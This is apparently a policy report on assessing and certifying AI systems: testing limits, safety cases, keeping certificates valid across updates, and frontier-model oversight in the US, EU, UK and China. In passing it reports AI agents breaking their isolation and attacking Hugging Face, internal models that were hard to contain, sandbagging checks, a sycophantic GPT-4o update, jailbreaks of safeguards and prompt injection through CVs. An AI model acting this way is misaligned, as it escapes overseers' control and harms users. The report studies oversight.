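If nobody can fully specify or test a model's behaviour, a vendor could try to support a narrower claim, such as that the model cannot perform a particular dangerous task at all (a capability ceiling). For example, if a model cannot plan a complex cyberattack, it matters less whether it would comply with a request to do so. A capability ceiling is easier to test because assessors can give the model a list of relevant tasks.

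However, Kaur points out that one reproducible success on a task shows that a model has an ability, while any number of failures may show only that the testers asked in the wrong way. Capability ceilings also rise quickly. According to IT Brew, the best AI agents could complete 2.5% of a set of freelance jobs in 2025 and about a fifth a year later. A capability ceiling is a good argument that a weak model is safe, but the argument becomes less convincing as models approach the dangerous ability.

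Developers can instead accept that the model will sometimes fail and add other protections, such as a filter that checks its answers. If the model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 1,000 and the filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, the combined failure rate is one in a million only if the two fail independently. They may not, for example because a request written in code might get past both.

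Butler and Finelli describe an experiment that tested this kind of independence by running 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by the fact that some inputs are harder for every version. Extra layers probably make an AI system safer, but a vendor has to test the layers together to find out how much.

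### Certified processes and safety cases

Assessors can also examine how a developer works, as notified bodies did with medical software that they could not test exhaustively. A developer with a good process is more likely to look for dangerous behaviour and fix what it finds.

Its track record supports only modest claims about the next product. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a process, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product succeeds, after n successes in n attempts, at

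(n + 1) / (n + 2).

A developer with nine safe releases would get 10/11, or about 91%. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the tenth model resembles the first nine, but developers usually release a new model because it can do more.

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence in one structured argument. A developer might argue that its model lacks the skill to design a biological weapon, that safeguards would block most attempts to use the model for that purpose, and that monitoring would catch the rest in time. Britain's Ministry of Defence has used a similar approach for software, asking contractors for evidence that a particular system is dependable instead of prescribing how to build it.

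The main advantage of a safety case is that it states the developer's assumptions, so critics can challenge them. For the agents, a safety case would have had to state that they could not communicate, and a reviewer could have asked for proof. But nobody can write down an assumption they don't know they are making. Combining evidence also helps less than one might hope. If a conclusion depends on three claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 85% sure that all three are true. Littlewood and Strigini found that a good process record followed by a long clean test justified more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

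Safety cases are better than checklists for systems that nobody can fully specify, provided that an independent reviewer tries to refute the argument. Without that review, a safety case is still a self-declaration, though a longer and more persuasive one.

### Restricting what the system can do

For many products, the most promising substitute is to restrict the system around the model. Suppose a bank uses a model to answer customers. If the model writes its own replies and can move money, the bank has to worry about everything it might do. If the model can only choose among 40 approved replies and has no access to accounts, an assessor can read them all and check that the access controls work. The model's behaviour is still unpredictable, but its possible effects are limited to those of sending the approved replies.

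This restriction follows Johnson and Butler's advice in *Design for Validation* to design aircraft computers so that engineers can verify them. It must be technical, because a line in the terms of service forbidding medical use does not stop a patient from asking about chest pain. Technical restrictions can also fail, as OpenAI's isolation of its agents did, so they need testing under attack.

Restricting an agent makes it less useful. People pay for general-purpose agents because these agents can handle tasks that nobody listed in advance, and a vendor that restricts its agent to 40 replies will lose customers to one that does not. Restrictions therefore suit a bank's customer service better than a frontier model sold to millions of people for any purpose.

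### Leaving the risk with insurers and vendors

An insurer can cover a product without a full specification if it has a rough idea of how often the product will cause losses and how large they will be. This works well for frequent, moderate losses, because the insurer soon learns the rate from claims and can charge careless vendors more.

Insurers have the same problem as testers with rare disasters. Suppose 1,000 firms use an AI agent for a year without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the annual rate could still be as high as 0.3% per firm. If a catastrophe costs €100 million, the expected annual loss per firm could be anything from zero to €300,000. The losses may also be correlated, since one flaw in a popular model could affect every customer in the same week. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments for decisions on excluding AI risks, and they urge governments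 to decide quickly.

Liability can make a vendor more careful even about dangers it does not know of, depending on the legal rule. If victims must prove negligence, the vendor can argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agents did. If it must pay regardless of what it knew, it has a reason to search for unknown failures, restrict the product or delay its release. However, this stricter rule may discourage useful products whose risks are small but hard to measure. Like any financial penalty, it also stops deterring once the possible harm exceeds what the vendor and its insurer can pay, and a reliable assessment before release would matter most in those cases.

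## Keeping an assessment valid when the product changes

An assessor examines one version of a product, but vendors keep releasing new ones. Suppose a hospital runs version 1.0 of a certified firewall, and the vendor releases version 1.0.1 to fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. The Common Criteria Users Forum's page *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains that a certificate for version 1.0 does not apply to version 1.0.1. The hospital must therefore choose between installing the fix, which leaves it with an uncertified firewall, and continuing to run the certified version with the flaw.

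Vendors have to release patches as fast as attackers find flaws, but certification schemes need time to review each change. Patel calls this the patch dilemma. Most hospitals should install the patch without waiting for the review. The choice is harder for a government agency whose purchasing rules require a certified version.

### Assurance continuity

Common Criteria uses a process called assurance continuity to extend a certificate to an updated version of a product without a completely new certification. The vendor writes an impact analysis report, which lists the changes and explains how each affects the evidence behind the certificate. *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from Sweden's certification body, CSEC, describes two routes. For a minor change, the scheme can "maintain" the certificate based on the report. For a major change, a laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing earlier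 results where they still apply.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines major and minor changes for the EU's own scheme. A change is major if it "may adversely impact the assurance" that the certificate expresses, and minor if it does not. Editorial changes are minor, but several minor changes can together count as a major one.

The regulation's examples of major changes include fixing an exploitable vulnerability, so the most urgent patches need re-evaluation. One reason to require this is that a hurried fix can break something else. The Cyber Resilience Act seems to treat such patches differently. Under the Commission's draft guidance on that act, the test was whether an update introduces new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate, and a simple security fix usually would not. A firewall maker that relies on an EU certificate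 to comply with the act may therefore find that the same patch is routine under the act but major under the certification scheme.

Keeping an assessment valid takes time even when the update is small. The vendor of CertAgent/Dhuma, software for issuing digital certificates, updated it from patch level 0.3 to 0.4. According to a maintenance document on the Common Criteria Portal, the revised Security Target is dated 4 January 2025 and the impact analysis report 7 March. The two months between these documents would be a long wait if attackers were exploiting a flaw.

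Assessing the vendor's patching process in advance can shorten the wait. The EU scheme's rules on assurance continuity, in a copy published by the legal website Lexaris, provide for patches made under a patch management process that was assessed as part of the certification. Vendors can also design products so that security patches rarely change the functions the laboratory evaluated, as Patel recommends.

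Maintenance does not guarantee that the vendor has fixed known flaws. Janovsky and colleagues read the 25 maintenance updates they found for products in which a vulnerability had appeared between certification and the update. One update changed the user guidance to make sure that a vulnerable feature, switched off by default, stayed off. The flawed code apparently remained in the product, so its safety depended on customers following the instructions. Other updates included the three-year delay and the flaws dismissed as out of scope, both described earlier. The researchers do not say how many of the 25 were satisfactory, so these cases show that the process allows such outcomes but not how common they are. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because the impact analysis reports are not public.

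### What changes in an AI system

A firewall vendor gives each release a number, but the provider of a hosted AI model can change it on its own servers without changing the name customers see. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and found that it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and users saw the name GPT-4o throughout.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, sorts the changes that can affect an AI system's risks into four layers:

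- The model, for example when the provider retrains it on new data.
- The surrounding system, including the tools it can use and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation).
- The safeguards, such as filters on its answers.
- The organisation, such as who supervises the system and who monitors it after release.

A change to any layer of a product can make its assessment out of date. In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Nobody had retrained the model, but xAI said that someone had altered the chatbot's system prompt without authorisation.

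Customers can also change a product, since many providers let them fine-tune a model on their own data, write system prompts and connect tools. A provider may have assessed the original model carefully and still know little about these versions. Schnurr finds nothing in the AI Act that directly requires a customer who modifies a system to tell the original provider.

Providers also test updates by sending some users to a new version and comparing the results. Two people may therefore use different versions of the same product on the same day, and an assessor who logs in as an ordinary customer can't be sure which version they are testing.

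### When the AI Act requires a new assessment

A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The amended text published by Osborne Clarke defines this as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that the modified system is legally a new one.

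Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release, or to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

If a hiring tool that advised recruiters begins to reject applicants automatically, its purpose has probably changed. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives the move from "decision support" to "automated decision" as an example. Schnurr asks what should happen in two harder cases, when an employer lowers the shortlist cut-off using the vendor's own settings page and when the vendor replaces the underlying language model. Either change could affect who gets an interview, and what should happen depends largely on what the initial assessment anticipated.

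This gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. For a hiring tool, the provider carries out the initial assessment itself and then decides whether that assessment covers a later change. A market surveillance authority could disagree, but only if it found out about the change.

A company that uses a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies that system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a company might try to avoid these duties by steering the model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then arguing that the model had not been substantially modified, even if the effect was the same. Regulators could prevent this by judging changes by their effects on the system's behaviour.

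Gradual change is another problem. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the Act's procedures assume an assessment at one point in time, and that the Commission had not said whether a provider "foresees" drift that stays within limits but is otherwise unpredictable. Schnurr suggests periodic checks on whether small updates have added up to a substantial one, much as the EU's Common Criteria scheme allows. Schnurr would otherwise exempt routine updates from reassessment, so that providers are not discouraged from improving their systems. The research series that includes Schnurr's paper received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that approach, but the concern is reasonable because a provider facing months of paperwork may put off fixing a bias it has found.

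*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes a much stricter rule, under which any change to a system's recorded configuration is a substantial modification. Nobody could argue about whether a change was large enough to count. But correcting a typing error in a system prompt would also trigger a new assessment, so the rule is practical only if most reassessment is quick and automatic. It also proposes that each claim of conformity carry a confidence level and an expiry date. The AI Act requires no confidence level, and it sets time limits on notified bodies' certificates but not on providers' own declarations.

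### Change plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices obtain approval for future changes along with the device. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A predetermined change control plan has three parts:

1. The maker describes each planned modification specifically enough that someone can test whether it worked.
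2. It sets out a protocol for making the modifications, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests, the pass marks and the way updates will reach users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's application. The maker can then release a planned modification without a new application, provided that the maker follows the protocol, the new version passes the tests, and the device keeps its intended use. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, which require a new application for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

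The FDA was using change control plans before Congress wrote them into law. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. Its maker used such a plan to allow for future modifications.

The FDA's approach is stricter than the AI Act's rule for hiring tools because an outsider reviews the plan, including the pass marks, before the maker can rely on it. It suits devices with a measurable task, where a maker can promise, for example, that a new version will recognise usable heart images at least as accurately as the old one. Writing a pass mark is much harder for a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes.

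A plan for one product can also leave out effects on others. Schnurr imagines a hospital where an AI system estimates the risk of surgery. It passes its score to a second system that advises on anaesthesia and a third that raises alarms on the ward. An update covered by the first system's plan makes that system more accurate for elderly patients. But the other two systems were tested with the old scores, so the alarms may become less reliable even though their own software hasn't changed.

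### Certifying the process

The third approach is to certify a vendor's process for developing and releasing software, and to examine only some of the resulting versions. The vendor then needs a new assessment when the process changes, the certificate expires or a version fails a spot check. Patel raises this option for software that vendors update weekly or daily, along with the option of certifying a small, stable core and letting the rest change. Neither option has a workable version under Common Criteria yet.

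Parts of the idea already exist elsewhere. The EU's module H, for example, relies on the maker's quality system. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, has treated small patches as routine changes if they break nothing and need no major redesign. Replacing every physical firewall to fix a vulnerability does not count as routine.

This approach largely removes the patch dilemma, because a fix made under the certified process is covered from the start. However, the certificate gives less assurance about the version a customer is using, since a vendor can follow a good process and still release a bad update.

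### A model that changes every month

Suppose a provider hosts a model that scores job applicants. Version 1 has a certificate on 1 January, and the provider then releases a new version every month. An assessment takes three months, and each certificate covers only the exact version assessed. Whenever the assessor finishes one assessment, it starts on the newest version.

| Date | Version in use | Version under assessment | Latest certified version |
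|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1 | None | 1 |
| 1 February | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 March | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 April | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 May | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 June | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 July | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 August | 8 | 8 | 5 |

After January, customers never use a certified version. The certificate for version 2 arrives two months after version 3 has replaced it. In general, if an assessment starts on release day and takes T months, and the provider updates every u months, the certificate covers the version in use for a share of the time equal to

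1 − T/u,

or for none of it if T is at least as long as u. With a three-month assessment, the provider would have to update only twice a year for customers to have a certified version half the time. Alternatively, a one-week check of every monthly version would cover about three-quarters of the time.

The provider could instead hold back each version until its assessment is complete. Customers would then always have a certified version, but three assessments would be running at any time, and every security fix would arrive three months late.

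The three approaches avoid some of this delay by treating updates differently. The table applies each approach to four updates. The FDA's rules cover only medical devices, so the FDA column shows how a similar plan would apply to a hiring tool.

| Update | AI Act | FDA-style change plan | Certified process |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: retraining on recent applications | No new assessment if the provider planned for it | Release after passing the planned tests | Release |
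| March: newer underlying language model | Probably a new assessment, unless planned | New review, unless the plan specifies the replacement and its tests | Release |
| April: scoring of applicants' videos | Very probably a new assessment | New review | Release only if the certified process covers new functions |
| May: fix for hidden instructions in CVs that fool the model | Probably no new assessment | Release if the plan covers such fixes or the ordinary rules allow it | Release |

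Under the AI Act, customers would get the retrained version in February and the security fix in May. If the other two updates each needed a full three-month assessment, the new language model would arrive in June and the video scoring in July. The wait could be shorter, because EU product guidance does not require makers to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. The provider of a hiring tool also does the assessment itself, so it controls the timetable.

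The change plan would produce similar dates, but an outside reviewer would have agreed to the February tests beforehand. With a certified process, all four updates could arrive on time. An assessor working on one version at a time could examine only four of the 12 versions released in a year. If it chose them at random, a bad version would have a one in three chance of being examined. The result would come three months after the release, when thousands of applicants might already have received unfair scores. Such spot checks can show that a process is failing, but they are too slow to protect the people affected by a particular version.

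A sensible approach would be to repeat the automated tests on every version and save the slower expert examination for new tools, new purposes and replacement models. Results from an earlier version are only indirect evidence about a new one, because retraining can change answers the provider didn't mean to change.

Outsiders also need to know when a product has changed. Patel recommends that certified devices have a command that reports whether they are still in the evaluated configuration. Similarly, the provider of a hosted model could publish a code computed from its weights, system prompt, tools and filters. If the code differed from the one on the certificate, customers would know they were using a version the assessor had not examined, although they would still have to trust the provider to compute the code honestly.

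## How frontier models are checked before release today

Several organisations may examine a frontier model before its release, but in the United States, Britain and the European Union none of them has to approve it. Suppose a Californian company with annual revenue of $2 billion has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to sell it around the world. The table shows the checks it could face in late 2026.

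| Check | Who checks | What they see | Standard | Can they stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Its own model and records | The developer's own framework | Only the developer can |
| EU rules on systemic risk | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the AI Office reviews its report | The report, and the model if the AI Office demands access | The AI Act and a code of practice, with risk limits set by the developer | No approval needed, but the AI Office can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
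| US testing agreements | A Commerce Department centre | Models, some with reduced safeguards | No published pass mark | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Security agencies | Certain models, for up to 30 days | A classified benchmark | Not under the order |
| UK testing | The AI Security Institute | Whatever the developer agrees to share | No pass mark | No |
| China's filing system | The provider or an assessor it hires, then the internet regulator | The provider's assessment and the service itself | A national standard, mainly on content | Yes |

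### The developer's own report

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and gives extra duties to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The company in the example meets both conditions, so it must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it every year. When it releases a model, it must also publish a report on the model's abilities, limitations and safety assessment results.

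Illinois and California share a narrow definition of catastrophic risk (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. A chatbot that harmed thousands of users in separate conversations would not meet this definition.

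Under SB 53, the company decides in its framework which tests to run and which results would be too dangerous. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the report on each model must state how far outside evaluators were involved, so a company that used none can comply by saying so. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the company may publish the report when it releases the model. State officials may therefore first read it on the day customers start using the model.

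After the release, the company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false statements about risk. The law excuses false statements that the company made reasonably and in good faith, such as when it honestly didn't know about a risk.

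A $1 million penalty is small for these companies. Even one with annual revenue of only $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so delaying a release by one day could cost it more than the fine. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have been much stricter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the earlier bill would have required annual outside audits and set penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, or up to $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

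The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step. Legislating too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed, so the law makes companies produce evidence that can inform later rules. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and gives government bodies ways to verify the companies' claims. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the state office that receives the companies' reports.

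This approach still relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. The law firm Akerman finds that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for checking that a developer follows its own framework. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without outside verification California may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Incident reports and whistleblowers can expose a false claim, but usually only after something has gone wrong or an employee has taken a personal risk. The Carnegie report itself says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

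CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two California laws from September 2026 that create a framework for independent assessments and a register of AI auditors. But in November the state's experts were still recommending that California make independent testing compulsory, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

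New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's. The main differences in New York's law include a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year, but only from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from disclosure to verification. The auditor will judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which mostly means following its own framework. As with a Security Target, a developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than a rival that made precise promises. A company could also release several models between audits.

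### Reporting to the EU's AI Office

The company's model is far above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so EU law presumes that it poses systemic risk. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold, so the notice may be due months before release. The AI Act also requires the company to test the model, including by attacking it, to reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure.

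Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the duties. The safety chapter focuses on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each signatory sets an acceptable level for each risk, explains its choice, and promises not to release a model that exceeds that level.

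Under the code, outside evaluators should also test the model, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through this process. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early, for example with a public call, and found nobody suitable. The second exception allows for the scarcity of qualified evaluators, but it means a shortage leads to less scrutiny. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a shortage of notified bodies can keep a face recognition system off the market.

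The signatory sends the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a detailed report on the model's risks and safeguards. The report is normally due by the time of release, though the signatory can sometimes send an interim version and complete it up to 15 working days later. The AI Office sees much more than the public does, but the signatory does not need its approval to release the model.

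Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in the example, 3% would be $60 million, or 60 times California's maximum for a single violation. These powers resemble market surveillance more than certification. Because they are so new, there is little evidence of how the AI Office will use them.

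### Voluntary testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests models for national security risks. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

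Developers also give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards. These help testers distinguish refusal from inability, since an ordinary version might refuse to write an attack program even if it is capable of it. CAISI can therefore learn things that no published report would show. But it has no published pass mark and cannot block a release, so developers decide for themselves how to respond to a worrying result.

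A second review comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), and covers models whose hacking abilities reach a classified threshold. The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

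The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The benchmark determines which models the government examines, but in conformity assessment terms the examination has no specified requirement that a covered model must meet. If the government found during its 30 days that a model was very good at breaking into banks' computer systems, the order would give no basis for deciding whether that was acceptable. The benchmark also concerns only hacking, so a model that could help design a biological weapon but had weak hacking skills would not be covered.

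The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the review could miss risks if major developers don't take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

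### A shutdown and a gated release

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the framework by their August deadline. The White House has kept its contents secret. Two events that summer suggested how the government might act in practice.

In the first, the government used an export control order to make Anthropic shut down its frontier models for 19 days, according to De Mooy. The Congressional Research Service mentions a single model, which had shown advanced cyber capabilities. Customers lost access without warning or a published explanation of what would restore it. The episode shows that the government can stop a model, but it used export law to do so, not the voluntary review. Companies would presumably consider this when deciding whether to cooperate with that review.

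In the second case, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected users for two weeks. De Mooy argues that this exposed gaps in the 30-day limit, because nobody had defined when the period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it ends. About 100 organisations had access to models under this system by August, but the government had not published how it chose them. A small security firm left off the list could not find out why, while its larger competitors used the new model to find flaws.

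De Mooy accepts that the government should review models for security before release, but objects to a review whose outcome depends on officials' discretion and companies' relationships with them. A developer cannot effectively challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. De Mooy would give developers written reasons and a right of appeal, and would allow release by default once the time limit expired. This default would protect companies from endless delay but could also reward a developer for being slow to provide access. The 30-day limit should therefore start only when the testers have what they need.

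Secrecy also makes the review less useful to buyers. Days after President Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. De Mooy notes that the government could let companies advertise that their models had completed the 30-day review. A hospital would then know that somebody had examined the model, but not what they had tested or found. The British banks likewise approved their PIN terminals on the basis of a secret report.

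### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six companies. As NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) explains, the one-page document asks each company to adopt four measures:

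- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
- An independent external auditor that assesses the controls.
- An independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Even so, it was a change of direction for the administration. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland) reports that officials had distrusted many outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters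 often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience".

In December, the companies agreed on dates for their commitments, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company will form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and will have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee by then. The commitments include no date for the auditors to finish their work.

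The auditors may therefore start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and the companies will write those standards themselves. The audits are still worth having if the auditors get good access, because they could show that a company's controls don't work as it believes. But each company can choose and pay its own auditor, and the accord has none of the protections that made Gujarat's auditors more honest, such as random assignment and repeat checks.

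### British testing and Chinese clearance

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before release under voluntary agreements. It is a government body with its own researchers, so developers do not pay it for a result. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 before release. They compared the model with earlier ones and found that it outperformed them mainly on hacking challenges involving cryptography. The published report described the model's capabilities but contained no recommendation on whether OpenAI should release it.

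AISI says that it is not a regulator and does not declare any system safe. Its work can still lead to safer models, because developers often fix the weaknesses it finds. In December 2025 it reported that its experts had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested. They needed about 10 minutes to find a general method of getting forbidden biological advice from one model, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. That is a large improvement, but both models would have failed a requirement that safeguards be unbreakable.

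China is the main example of mandatory clearance. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China and its provincial offices review chatbots before general release, and companies cannot legally launch them without approval. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

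The standard sets numerical pass marks, which the Western checks lack. A 2024 technical document that became the basis for a national standard requires the provider to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of a set it is supposed to answer. The last rule prevents a provider from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive.

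The provider can do this assessment itself or hire an outsider, so even China's system begins with something close to self-declaration. But officials then question the model themselves and can refuse approval. In 2024, the Financial Times reported that one company spent months on the process, failing its first attempt without a clear explanation and having to ask its peers what to change.

Most of the risks in China's standard concern content, such as political material that the state forbids, discrimination and violations of privacy. A model could pass and still be dangerously good at hacking. Approval is also required only for services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer can use a model internally or offer it only abroad without it. China's example shows that a government can require approval for hundreds of AI services, but not that such a system can detect the catastrophic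 risks people fear from frontier models.

### How much still depends on the developer's word

The company in the example could release its model in the United States after testing it internally and publishing its own report, even if it declined every invitation to let the government examine the model. In Europe it would also have to report to an authority that can demand access, but it would still judge for itself whether the risks were acceptable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulation that focuses on published safety frameworks. Such regulation amounts to a form of self-declaration, though a better documented one than most.

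An AI developer's declaration is weaker than one under module A in one important respect, because the developer mostly declares that it has followed its own plan, whereas the maker of a bedside lamp declares that the lamp meets requirements that lawmakers wrote. If the developer's plan allows a dangerous ability, the model can be dangerous even when the declaration is true.

The voluntary tests provide independent evidence, and the testers at CAISI and AISI probably understand some risks better than a typical notified body. Reputation also gives companies a reason to act on what these testers find. But the developer decides whether to take part and whether to delay a release, and buyers rarely see the full results. The governments that can examine dangerous abilities most closely have not made release conditional on their findings. China does set a condition for release, but it mainly concerns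 what a chatbot may say.

The problem extends beyond these countries. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in institutions than in evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for controlling AI deployment or sharing incident reports. Several Chinese AI developers contributed to the report, but its finding is consistent with the gaps in the Western systems.

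### Doubts inside the companies

Employees at AI companies see models that outsiders may not know exist. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

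OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The July attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point, because the agents that carried it out were running in an internal evaluation. A check just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

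The employees' doubts deserve weight because these employees have seen the tests, and many of them probably own shares that would lose value if their company fell behind. But it is unclear how many employees have doubts, and those who do may be more likely to talk to reporters. The companies' replies suggest that they take the risks seriously, and holding back a profitable model would be good evidence that they do. But the replies are promises about decisions the companies will make while competing with each other, and outsiders can't use them to check whether the employees are right.

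CAISI or AISI could help settle the question if a company gave them the internal model, but no company is required to do so. An employee responsible for assessing these risks can report them to the California authorities, and SB 53 forbids the company from retaliating. The law does not let the state hold back the model while it investigates.

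## Proposals for tiered assessment of frontier AI

Developers do not need any American agency's approval to release a frontier model, and no American law requires them to open their records to an outside auditor until the Illinois audits begin in 2028. Several proposals would change this. Brundage and colleagues suggest four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer gives. Bills in Congress deal with who must be audited, who does the auditing, and what happens if the result is bad.

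### Four levels of audit

The first table shows what an auditor does at each level, and the second shows what the audit can be expected to find.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its ordinary interface, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous abilities, limited attempts to break safeguards, interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
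| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals of key systems, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, safety cases, past incidents | Repeats of some company tests, extensive attacks, checks for deliberate underperformance and that customers use the audited model | About $1 million or more | By mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including model weights, training data and internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring of models and computing use, review of major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
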